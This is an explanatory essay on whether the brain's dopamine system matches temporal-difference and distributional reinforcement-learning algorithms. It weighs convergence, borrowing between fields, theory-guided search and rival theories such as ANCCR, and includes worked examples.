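# Do Brains and AI Systems Converge on the Same Valuation Algorithms, or Do Researchers Find What They Look For?

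## What does it mean to say that the brain matches a reinforcement-learning algorithm?

Reinforcement learning means using reward and punishment, rather than a teacher's correct answers, to learn which actions to take. The learner, an animal or a computer program, tries things, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in animals since the late nineteenth century, computer scientists have written algorithms that do it, and neuroscientists have traced brain circuits that use reward to shape later choices. Collins (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that these communities use the same name for overlapping but different things.

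In the 1990s, a few researchers who knew both computing and neuroscience noticed that the firing of certain neurons in monkeys resembled the error term in a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have since reported matches with newer algorithms, including distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole spread of possible future rewards rather than only the average. Whether these matches show that brains and AI systems have arrived at the same solution depends on what "match" means and how the matches came about.

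### Value and the error term

Most of these algorithms center on value, the total reward a learner expects to collect from a given situation onward. A situation can have a high value even if it yields no reward itself, as the entrance to a corridor does for a hungry rat that knows there is food at the far end. Later rewards usually count for less. This discounting uses a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A reward on the next step counts in full, one a step later is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away adds 0.81 to the value.

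How does a learner come by its values? It could wait until everything has played out, add up what it got, and average over many tries. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, illustrate the alternative with a drive home from work. You leave the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Twenty-five minutes later you are stuck in a jam and think you need another 25. You don't have to get home to know that 30 was too low; you can move the first estimate toward 50 right there on the highway. Temporal-difference (TD) learning works like this: it corrects each prediction using the next prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. The size of the correction depends on the TD error:

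δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

V(current) is the learner's estimate of the value of the situation it is leaving, and V(next) is its estimate for the situation it has just entered. The reward that arrives on the way is r, γ is the discount, and δ (delta) is the error. The sum r + γV(next) is a new estimate of the same value as V(current), but it includes one step of real experience. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than predicted. The learner adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate, so that V(current) becomes V(current) + αδ, where α (alpha) is the learning rate.

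The TD error is one kind of reward prediction error, which is any difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted. An older, simpler kind comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of animal conditioning. It compares the reward received with the prediction and has no term for the next situation.

A small example shows what the extra term does. A light comes on (the cue), a delay follows, and then a reward of 1 arrives. The parameters are γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and V(cue) and V(delay) start at 0. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the period before it predicts reward poorly, and that period's value is fixed at 0. The value after the reward is also 0, because no more reward follows.

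On the first trial, there is no error until the reward arrives. The reward is completely unexpected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that is added to V(delay), which rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from cue to delay also produces an error because the delay now has some value, so δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and V(cue) rises to 0.25. The reward is now half expected, so its error is δ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(delay) rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the light produces an error of 0.25 as soon as it appears, because it takes the learner from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.25.

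| | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error at the time of reward | V(cue) afterward | V(delay) afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Trial 3 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After long training | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained, reward omitted | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The errors on every rewarded trial add up to 1, and learning moves them earlier, to the first moment the reward can be predicted. After training, the error is +1 at the unexpected cue and 0 at the predicted reward. If the reward then fails to come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, even though nothing has happened in the outside world at that moment.

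### The monkey recordings

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence other neurons. Most of the cells that produce it sit in two clusters in the midbrain, but their fibres reach a long way. Sutton and Barto put the number of contacts a single fibre makes in its target areas at roughly 500,000. That makes these cells good candidates for broadcasting one number to much of the brain. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) was the first paper to state explicitly that this number might be a prediction error. The better-known statement came a year later in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997).

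The 1997 article reviews recordings that Wolfram Schultz's laboratory had already made. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired the burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing dropped below its baseline at the time the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and no sight or sound marked the moment. The burst at the light, the lack of response to the juice, and the drop when no juice came match the last two rows of the table.

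Earlier experiments had shown that the neurons were not simply responding to movement or to anything the monkey touched. As monkeys reached into a covered box, the neurons fired when a hand touched food but not when it touched a bare wire. Montague and colleagues report that over 80% of the recorded cells behaved this way.

Another task distinguished the TD error from the simpler Rescorla–Wagner error, which can explain the burst and the dip at the time of juice but not the burst at the cue. The experimenters added an instruction light exactly one second before the light that told the monkey to move. The response shifted again, this time to the instruction light, and the neurons stopped responding to the later one. In another version, the gap between the two lights varied randomly from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, and the neurons did respond to the second light, whose timing the monkey could not predict.

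The pattern holds for most of the cells but not all, with Schultz and colleagues giving a range of 55 to 80% for each type of response. Independent teams later found the same pattern in rodents, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, but individual cells can fit it much less well than the group average does. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that, of 44 neurons in rats, 13 changed their firing significantly for unexpected rewards and 7 for omitted ones, though the group as a whole shifted in the predicted direction in both cases. The test compared only five early trials with five late ones, so a cell that missed the significance threshold isn't necessarily a counterexample. Still, the claim that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors applies to the population rather than to every cell.

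### Three strengths of match

Suppose the recordings are exactly as described. At least three different claims could follow from them, and people often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that brain and algorithm show the same signature, meaning a pattern in data that an algorithm predicts and that researchers take as a sign of it. The 1997 comparison supports this claim directly. But different algorithms can produce the same signature. Imagine a second learner that, unlike the TD learner, waits until the end of each trial and then moves its values for the cue and the delay halfway toward the reward it got. Both values go 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and end at 1, as the TD learner's do. If some part of this learner subtracts each expectation from the next one, that part will show +1 at the cue, 0 at the reward and −1 at an omission. Yet the learner never corrected one prediction with another,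 which is the central idea of TD learning. The two learners are indistinguishable in a fully trained animal and differ only during learning. After one trial, the second learner already values the cue at 0.5, while the TD learner still has it at 0.

A stronger claim is that the neurons perform the same computation. Their firing would then have to track r + γV(next) − V(current) for rewards of any size and at any time, because the brain combines signals carrying those quantities to compute the difference. There is evidence that the firing scales with the error. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, describes responses that grow with the gap between received and expected reward. It adds that dips in firing have a narrower range than bursts, since firing rates cannot fall below zero. (Montague and colleagues had allowed for negative errors by treating the firing rate as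 δ plus a baseline.) The wiring was more speculative. Schultz and colleagues hypothesized that the anatomy supplies everything a brain would need to build the error: a measure of reward, a signal for the change in predicted reward, and a place where the two add up. They also wrote that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over the seconds after it appears, and every V in the formula depends on that representation.

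*A Primer on Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* distinguishes a system's goal, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Predicting important events is a goal, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule and the TD rule are different procedures that serve it. Any animal that learns to expect juice after a light shares that goal with a TD program, so a match at this level doesn't show that they use the same procedure.

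The strongest claim is that the same computation plays the same role in learning in both the brain and the algorithm. In the algorithm, the prediction error δ changes the values. Schultz and colleagues also required that the error reach the areas that make the predictions and be able to alter the connections there. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) describes dopamine as both signalling surprise about reward and driving the gradual updating of values.

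Recordings of neurons cannot show that a signal causes learning, however well they fit the algorithm, because the signal may only accompany learning. Sutton and Barto describe several experiments that tested for causation with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. In a 2009 experiment, mice came to prefer the side of a chamber where they received bursts of dopamine-neuron activity. A 2013 experiment used blocking, in which animals learn nothing about a sound added to a light that already predicts food perfectly, because there is no prediction error left to learn from. Artificial dopamine bursts at the time of the predicted reward made rats learn about the sound anyway. The bursts also kept rats responding after rewards had stopped, when the usual dips in dopamine activity would have let the behaviour fade.

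That is good evidence for the job but weaker evidence for the computation. Sutton and Barto point out that none of these experiments showed that the bursts are specifically like a TD error. A plain "that was good" signal, injected at the right moment, might have taught the animals just as well. So showing that the bursts do the job doesn't necessarily establish the weaker claims. The case for the strongest claim has to combine recordings, which bear on the computation, with interventions, which bear on the job.

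The published wording varies accordingly. In 1997, Schultz and colleagues called the neurons' output "consistent with" a prediction error. Schultz (2015) wrote in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that the signals "implement basic constructs of reinforcement learning theory". Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) wrote in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that the brain already uses distributional reinforcement learning. Such inferences are common well beyond dopamine research. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examine how researchers infer which algorithm the brain runs from a model's resemblance to behaviour or brain activity. If the brain ran TD learning, the neurons would show the pattern they do, but it doesn't follow that the brain runs TD learning, because another algorithm might produce the same pattern.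 Evidence that other candidates would not have produced it strengthens the inference.

### Four explanations of a match

Two systems converge when they independently arrive at the same solution because the problem has few good ones. In a critique of NeuroAI, the programme of advancing AI through brain research, Murray argues that algorithms succeed in AI because they are powerful and efficient, and that the brain might use them for the same reasons. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, who worked on the distributional result at DeepMind, conclude that AI research is on the right track. If convergence explains the matches, they should appear between systems with no common history, and brains should use good algorithms more often than mediocre ones. The resemblance should also be closest in the features any learner needs to solve the problem, and loose in the arbitrary details.

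The second possibility is that the fields borrowed from each other. Schultz and colleagues say that behavioural data on how animals learn predictions originally inspired the TD algorithm. According to the NSF, the US government's science-funding agency, an early success of TD learning was explaining animal learning that the Rescorla–Wagner model could not. A rule that people designed with conditioned animals in mind will match those animals to some extent, and that match is weak evidence of what an unrelated designer would have come up with. If the fields did borrow, there should be a written record of it, and the match should be closest in whatever was copied.

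Another approach is theory-guided search, in which researchers choose an algorithm and then look for its signatures in data. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson say they asked whether the brain uses distributional methods because those methods had worked very well in artificial networks. Researchers have since applied this approach to AI models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe (a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity) to find TD errors, and calls the units it finds "dopamine neurons". Experiments also tend to fit the theory's assumptions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) sets up the learning problem with separate situations, separate actions and a fixed end, and notes that this is a common setting for neuroscience experiments.

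A guided search can find something real. Astronomers found Neptune by pointing a telescope where a calculation had placed it. But they also reported sightings of Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that another calculation had placed inside Mercury's orbit. If guided search explains many of the reported matches between brains and algorithms, the matches should cluster around whichever algorithms were well known at the time. Searches that fix no algorithm in advance should find something messier, and people who look hard enough for a wrong algorithm should seem to find it too. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw described to The Transmitter how his own expectations had influenced him. When a collaborator brought him puzzling dopamine recordings from mice in a virtual maze, he advised fitting them to the standard prediction-error model, sure that it would work. It didn't, and he later said that he had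 been "just so blinded". The episode shows that expectations can steer an analysis and that data can still prove them wrong.

Finally, several theories may predict the same data. Researchers have proposed that dopamine marks novelty, sets the speed of learning, or prompts an animal to look back for the cause of something meaningful. Some of them think the TD account needs replacing rather than repairing. If two theories both predict a burst at the light and a dip when the juice is missing, seeing that pattern favours neither. We would then expect the rival theories to make the same predictions for the classic task but different ones for new tasks designed to separate them.

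These explanations can all hold at once. Engineers might take a learning rule from research on animal conditioning and keep it because it performs well. Neuroscientists might then look for that rule in the brain and find it in recordings that another formula fits too. Convergence and borrowing are competing explanations of why a real match exists, while guided search and rival theories affect how much of a match there is. The same result can therefore be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. The 1997 comparison is good evidence that dopamine firing follows prediction errors in simple tasks, but poor evidence that animals and engineers arrived at the algorithm separately, because the paper itself traces the algorithm to research on conditioning.

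## Were the algorithm and the brain signal discovered independently?

A match between a brain and an algorithm supports convergence only if the two arose independently. If the algorithm's designers copied the animal, the two would match no matter how many good solutions the problem had.

Even a moderate chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an engineer working independently would arrive at the brain's algorithm with probability 0.9 if the problem has few good solutions, and 0.1 if it has many. A match is then nine times as likely if there are few, so a match is strong evidence for convergence. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the engineer took the idea from animals, in which case a match is certain. The probabilities become 0.95 and 0.55, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. With an 80% chance of copying, the ratio is about 1.2,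 and a match is almost no evidence for convergence.

But copying is usually partial. Engineers can borrow one part of a design and work out another themselves, so the history of each part has to be traced separately.

### From conditioned animals to TD learning

The Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972 describes how an animal comes to associate cues, such as lights and sounds, with an outcome such as food. After each trial, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

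ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total)

Here λ (lambda) is the strength that the outcome can support, which is 0 on a trial without food. V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and α and β are the learning rates for the cue and the outcome. The term in brackets is the prediction error. All the cues share it, which is how the rule accounts for blocking.

Engineers, like psychologists, developed rules that correct predictions in proportion to their errors. Montague and colleagues point out that essentially all adaptation rules in engineering do this, citing work from as early as 1960. That year, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a rule with nearly the same mathematical form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. This looks like a small case of convergence, although Widrow and Hoff, like psychologists, used the language of reward and punishment.

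The Rescorla–Wagner rule fails on second-order conditioning. If a dog learns that a light means food and then hears a tone before the light, with no food, it starts responding to the tone even though food has never followed it. Suppose the associative strengths are V(light) = 1 and V(tone) = 0, and the learning rate αβ is 0.5. The rule treats the whole trial as one event without food, so the error is 0 − (0 + 1) = −1 and the tone's strength falls to −0.5. The rule therefore wrongly predicts that the dog will take the tone as a sign that no food is coming.

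TD learning goes through the trial step by step. On the step from tone to light, with γ = 1, the error is δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, V(tone) rises to 0.5, and the dog should respond to the tone. The error is positive only because it includes the value of the next situation, the light. If γ is 0, that term disappears and the TD error becomes the Rescorla–Wagner error.

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review from the AI company DeepMind, describes the development of TD methods as "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. It singles out second-order conditioning as particularly relevant to their origin.

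The link runs through particular people. In 1972 Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, proposed that single neurons are hedonists, each seeking its own version of pleasure and avoiding its own version of pain. In the late 1970s a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst took on a project to assess the idea's scientific merit. Andrew Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher and Richard Sutton as a graduate student. In 1978 Sutton described learning rules driven by the change from one prediction to the next, and by 1981 he and Barto had turned them into a model of animal conditioning. In 1983 they and Charles Anderson used a temporal-difference (TD) method to balance a pole on a moving cart. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* followed in 1988 and presented TD learning as a general way to predict the behaviour of an incompletely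 known system.

So it is no great surprise that TD learning fits the behaviour of conditioned animals. Its fit to dopamine neurons is more surprising, because nobody who designed these rules knew how those neurons respond to reward, and a brain could presumably produce second-order conditioning without any group of cells broadcasting a single error that can be positive or negative. The dopamine match is a success for TD learning as a theory of animals, but it is weak evidence about what algorithm an engineer who had never thought about animals would have designed.

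### Engineers who started elsewhere

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its score for a board position using the scores of positions that came later in play. Samuel did not mention animal learning. He apparently got the idea from Claude Shannon, who had suggested in 1950 that a chess program could score positions and improve its scoring as it played. Sutton and Barto recognized the connection to their own work only afterward.

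Ian Witten came closer still in a paper he first submitted in 1974 and published in 1977. He proposed the simplest form of TD learning, which stores one value per situation, as part of an automatic controller. This rule appears to be the earliest TD rule in print. Sutton and Barto came across the paper in 1981, as they were finishing their own work on control.

The target of the TD update, r + γV(next), also has a root outside psychology. In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman and others studied how to control a system to minimize or maximize some measure of its behavior. Bellman's equation sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over what might happen. TD learning is a way to solve that equation from experience, without a full description of the system. Chris Watkins fully combined the two lines of work in 1989.

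Samuel's and Witten's work is better evidence of convergence than the dopamine recordings. Samuel wanted to win at checkers and Witten wanted to control a machine, yet both arrived at or close to the rule that came from modelling conditioned animals. These are only two cases, and neither man worked in isolation. Witten's paper grew out of a trial-and-error learning machine by John Andreae, and ideas from animal psychology had been circulating in computing since at least 1948, when Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine. But engineers can borrow a problem from animals without borrowing the solution. If they borrowed the problem of learning from reward, the fact that several people solved it in the same way is still some evidence of convergence.

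### The recordings came before the theory

Wolfram Schultz began with an interest in Parkinson's disease and did not set out to find prediction errors. In Parkinson's, dopamine neurons die and patients have trouble starting actions, moving and thinking. Schultz (1986), in *Responses of Midbrain Dopamine Neurons to Behavioral Trigger Stimuli in the Monkey*, recorded these neurons in healthy monkeys as they reached for food.

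*Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli* (Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg, 1993) supplied some of the key recordings for the later theory. Two monkeys learned three lever-pressing tasks in turn. During learning, 25% of 76 dopamine neurons responded to the juice reward. Once the monkeys had mastered a task, only 9% of 163 did, while 44% responded to the instruction light that opened each trial. No neuron kept firing through the delay between the instruction light and the light that told the monkey to move. The experimenters took this to mean that dopamine neurons do not encode the expectation of reward. They still attributed the brief bursts to basic processes of attention and motivation.

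The silence during the delay had led the experimenters away from reward expectation, but it is what TD learning predicts for an error signal. An expectation has to last through the delay, whereas a trained learner has an error only when the first cue appears, as long as everything afterward happens on schedule.

Theorists supplied this reading. Montague and colleagues had been publishing since 1992 on how widely branching brain systems could make and spread predictions, and in 1996 they applied their model to Schultz's existing data. The University of Cambridge (2017), announcing a prize that Schultz shared, credits Peter Dayan with realizing that the firing pattern matched a signal already known from AI. Other theorists noticed the resemblance around the same time. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) called the connection between theory and experiment "striking".

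This order of events makes it unlikely that the experimenters chose their tasks or cells to produce TD errors, because they had a different theory in mind. The theorists had more freedom, because they already had a model, were looking for a brain system it could describe, and fitted it to results they knew. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson write that thousands of experiments have since tested and validated the theory, but it was famous by then, and later experimenters could design their tasks around it.

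### A newer algorithm, and a search for it

Distributional reinforcement learning has a shorter history, much of it at DeepMind. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos published an algorithm that learned, for each action in an Atari video game, the probabilities of 51 possible totals of future reward, which were fixed in advance. The same year, Dabney, Munos and others published a version that instead learned quantiles, the reward totals below which fixed shares of outcomes fall.

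The quantile version needs only a small change to TD learning. For example, a predictor might move up by 0.9 of a small step whenever the reward beats its prediction, and down by 0.1 of a step whenever the reward falls short. It stops drifting when the two kinds of movement balance, so that 0.9 times the chance of a better reward equals 0.1 times the chance of a worse one. At that point only one reward in ten is better than predicted, so this optimistic predictor settles at the 90th percentile. Reversing the weights gives a pessimistic predictor that settles at the 10th. A set of predictors with different weights maps out the whole spread of rewards.

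Engineers cared about distributional methods because they worked. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that these methods can improve the performance of deep learning systems by a factor of two or more, partly because they help a network form better internal representations.

These algorithms still drew partly on biology. They kept the prediction error of TD learning, and many built on DQN, an Atari-playing program that stores past experiences and learns from them again later. Hassabis and colleagues report that theories of memory in the mammalian brain directly inspired this replay. A match between brains and algorithms in these inherited parts would be weak evidence of convergence. The spread of optimistic and pessimistic predictors was new and owed much less to animal research, so a match there would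 be stronger evidence.

The search for the brain signal was not independent of the AI work. Dabney and colleagues say that recent AI research inspired their hypothesis. They had three reasons to look for the algorithm in the brain: it had improved performance in AI, the brain uses distributions in other domains, and a brain could plausibly implement it. Some versions of the algorithm are more biologically plausible than others. It is easier to imagine neurons weighing good and bad surprises differently than shifting a 51-bar chart and fitting it back onto fixed bars. So they looked for an algorithm that had succeeded in AI and that a brain could plausibly run.

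Dabney and Munos helped invent the algorithm and then helped look for it in mice. This was not improper, since the people who know an algorithm best are well placed to derive its predictions. But it means the two discoveries were not independent in the way Schultz's recordings and TD learning were.

Searching with a hypothesis also has an advantage. Montague and colleagues explained results that were already known, but the distributional hypothesis could have been contradicted by the data. It implied that dopamine neurons would differ in their reversal points, the reward sizes at which their responses change from below baseline to above it. The standard theory implied that they would not.

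| | TD learning | Distributional reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the algorithm | Models of animal conditioning, with other roots in game playing and control | Engineering, on top of TD learning |
| What its designers knew about dopamine firing | Nothing relevant | The prediction-error theory was already well known |
| Order of events | Recordings first, TD interpretation later | Algorithm first, then a search for it in the brain |
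| Best reason to trust the match | The experimenters were not looking for it | The new part did not come from animals |
| Main reason for doubt about convergence | Borrowing | Theory-guided search |

### Does finding an algorithm in the brain validate it?

Hassabis and colleagues think it does. Their premise is that a general intelligence has a vast number of possible designs, few of which work, and that the human brain is the only proof that any do. If a known algorithm then turns up in the brain, they count this as "strong support for its plausibility as an integral component" of such an intelligence. They intend the argument to guide spending. If an algorithm performs disappointingly in machines but the brain depends on it, they think engineers should keep working on it.

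For TD learning, the argument is partly circular. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) make the same case for general readers in *AI and Neuroscience*, but also say that the original idea of reinforcement learning came from theories of animal learning. They call the exchange between the fields a virtuous circle. That exchange may well be a good way to generate ideas, but it is weaker as evidence, because animal learning is both the source of the algorithm and what is used to confirm it.

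The distributional case avoids most of that problem, and Dabney and Kurth-Nelson say that the brain finding "validates" the algorithm. But support from the brain matters most when an algorithm performs poorly, and this one had already raised scores on Atari games, which gave engineers a better reason to keep it than the mouse data did. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson also appeal to the brain as the most intelligent entity known, although the recordings came from mice. An algorithm in a mouse's midbrain may well be useful for learning about rewards, but it is a much bigger claim that general intelligence needs it.

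Selective search weakens the argument further, even if every reported match is real. Suppose ten algorithms work well in AI and ten are mediocre, and the brain uses three of each. Researchers who look only for the good ones will find three matches and miss the other three, so brains will seem to favour algorithms that work well. To show that they do, researchers also have to look for the mediocre ones.

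If finding an algorithm in the brain should raise our confidence that it is essential to general intelligence, then failing to find it should lower that confidence. Suppose you start at 50%, and you expect a search of the brain to find the algorithm 60% of the time if it is essential and 30% of the time if it isn't. Finding it should raise your confidence to 67%, and failing to find it should lower your confidence to 36%.

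Hassabis and colleagues treat such failures differently. They consider biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", and they discuss a prominent failure, backpropagation, which trains most neural networks by passing errors backward through the layers. It long seemed impossible for a brain because it appeared to need backward connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, which mammalian brains don't have. It also needs each connection to use error information from distant parts of the network, while real synapses rely mainly on local signals. In response, researchers devised variants that still learn with fixed random backward connections or purely local updates.

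That was sensible, because backpropagation works and engineers had no reason to give it up. The brain may also turn out to do something similar. But if an algorithm's good performance makes a mismatch with the brain nearly irrelevant, a match should be nearly irrelevant too. And if researchers can adjust an algorithm until it fits the brain, a later match is weaker evidence about the version the engineers built.

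Researchers do sometimes publish results that don't fit their expectations. Ben Engelhard's virtual-maze recordings didn't match what his collaborator Nathaniel Daw expected, and they and their colleagues published the mismatch in 2019. According to The Transmitter, the neurons responded variously to visual cues, movement and cognitive demands. Daw and his colleagues later modified the theory so that each neuron signals errors based on its own limited share of the brain's input.

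That result was newsworthy because a famous theory had failed. A laboratory that looked for a recent AI algorithm in its recordings and found nothing would have a much less interesting paper to write. It might also get little encouragement from funders. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter he was concerned that grants go to people whose theories fit well with those of the people awarding them. How much this matters depends on how many searches go unreported. If researchers tried twenty algorithms that the brain does not use, and each search had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent match. Someone who read only about that match would not know about the other nineteen searches.

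## Can the temporal-difference account of dopamine be shown to be wrong?

The TD rule specifies how to correct a value, but not what the values are attached to. Experimenters can see the light, the lever and the juice, but not the animal's state representation, meaning the way it divides its experience into situations and gives each one a value. A theorist has to assume a state representation before the rule yields any prediction, so when a prediction fails, either the rule or the assumption may be wrong.

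A successful fit supports a theory only if the theory could have failed to fit the data. If some version of TD learning can reproduce any possible dopamine recording, thousands of successful fits are much weaker evidence about the brain than they appear.

### What a defender can adjust

The discount factor, γ, is the simplest part of the account to adjust. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues taught mice that sugar water followed a tone after 3 seconds, then lengthened the delay to 9. If γ is 0.9 per second, the value of the tone drops from 0.73 to 0.39, and the burst of dopamine at the tone should shrink by nearly half. The measured burst did not change significantly. A defender could answer that mice discount delayed rewards less steeply. If γ is 0.99, the predicted drop is only about 6%, which a small experiment would probably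 miss.

But researchers can measure γ. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) cites one estimate of 0.56 per second from mice and another of about 0.9. Neither is high enough to explain the missing drop, so this defence of the temporal-difference account appears to fail.

Theorists can also change what goes into the formula. Kutlu (2022) found that new stimuli with no link to reward raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, the main target of midbrain dopamine neurons. The response fades as mice get used to the stimulus. The formula doesn't account for this if r stands only for juice or sugar, but it does if novelty itself counts as a small reward.

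Researchers have the most freedom in choosing the state representation, because experience can be divided up in unlimited ways. This is the central complaint of Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the laboratory behind Jeong's experiments, in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. He sees a danger that the prediction-error theory "could literally fit everything". Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, replied that Jeong's team may have refuted "a model instance" but fell far short of refuting the model class, which includes every version of the theory made by changing its adjustable parts. His group ran the same tests and found that prediction-error models could explain most of the data.

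Paton is right about the logic, as Namboodiri concedes, but Namboodiri answers that an animal can't use a different algorithm for each paper. As far as he knows, no single version captures everything that researchers have credited to the family. He also objects that the field counts a success for one version as support for the whole family, but a failure as evidence against only that version. Evidence counted this way can hardly show the theory to be wrong.

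### Dopamine ramps

The best-known adjustments concern ramps in dopamine. As a rodent approaches a reward it knows is there, dopamine in the striatum can climb steadily. Researchers first reported this in 2013, and it was not what the original theory predicted.

In a corridor of four places with a reward of 1 at the end and a discount factor γ of 0.9, a fully trained temporal-difference learner gives the places values of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The prediction error on the step from the second place to the third is δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and every other step also gives 0. The error therefore stays flat even though value rises along the corridor. Namboodiri points out that a ramp of errors couldn't last. A large error near the reward would raise the value of the place just before it, which would shrink the error on the next run.

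Some theorists concluded that dopamine carries value itself in these tasks. Others still held that it signals a prediction error, but changed other assumptions of the model. They proposed that the animal may be unsure exactly where it is, or that its learned values may decay, so it always has something to relearn.

A dual-process model published in 2026 gives the animal two ways of valuing a place. One system stores values and updates them slowly by TD learning. The other works values out on the spot from a map of how far away the goal is and a memory of how good it was last time. The error becomes

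δ = r + γV_mix(next) − V_stored(current)

where V_mix is a weighted average of the stored and inferred values. The inferred values enter only the new estimate because the purpose of the error is to correct the stored ones. Early in training, the stored values in the corridor are still near 0 while the inferred ones are already about right. With equal weights, the errors on the first three steps are about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45, which is a ramp.

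A model with an extra system and a mixing weight will fit more data, but there is a reason for this one's odd formula. In simulations, the model learned faster than plain TD learning, whereas using the inferred values on both sides of the formula slowed learning. It also predicts that ramps fade as the stored values approach the inferred ones. In mice running between two rewards on a track, the ramps did fade over long training, and they returned when the rewards changed. Researchers knew this before anyone built the model, so a fairer test would be to silence the pathway from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. If the model is right, this should abolish the ramps.

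In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found ramps only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trial. The dual-process equations contain no term for that gap, so the result hints at a competing explanation.

### A theory that learns backward from the reward

Namboodiri's group proposed a replacement called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. A TD learner predicts what will follow a cue, whereas an ANCCR learner starts from an important event, such as a reward, and searches its memory for what came before.

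Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets sugar after 10 of them, and never gets sugar without a tone. Looking forward, the tone predicts sugar only 10% of the time. Looking backward, a tone preceded the sugar 100% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, converts the backward figure into the forward one:

P(sugar after tone) = P(tone before sugar) × P(sugar) / P(tone) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

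The full algorithm works in continuous time. At each reward, it compares the strength of each recent cue's memory trace with that trace's average strength, because a cue that is always present doesn't help explain the reward. It converts the result into a forward prediction, takes a weighted sum of the result and the prediction, and then adjusts for what other cues already explain. On this theory, dopamine signals the adjusted value and marks the current event as one whose cause is worth learning. Once a tone has become important, the animal can look for the tone's cause too.

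ANCCR reproduces many of the classic results in simulations, including blocking and the effects of reward size and probability. Researchers therefore can't use the burst at the cue to decide between the theories. Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which they expected the theories to make different predictions, and used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The table gives six of the comparisons.

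| Experiment | Prediction of the TD version tested | Prediction of ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced mice get sugar at random times | Response to sugar shrinks slightly | Response grows | It grew in every mouse |
| Same task, long gaps compared with short ones | Larger response after a short gap | Larger response after a long gap | Larger after a long gap |
| Mice learn that a tone predicts sugar | Response to the tone grows in step with anticipatory licking | Response grows well before the licking | It grew well before |
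| The sugar stops coming | Response to the tone vanishes as licking stops | Response outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
| Extra sugar arrives without a tone | No change in the response to the tone | Rapid drop | It dropped faster than when the sugar stopped |
| A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar has come | A dip at the second tone | A smaller burst | A smaller burst |

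The first result is hard for almost any version of the temporal-difference account to explain. A reward can't produce a larger prediction error than it does when it is wholly unexpected, as the first drops of sugar were. The mice licked up the sugar eagerly from the first delivery, which counts against the possible defense that they had yet to find out how good it was.

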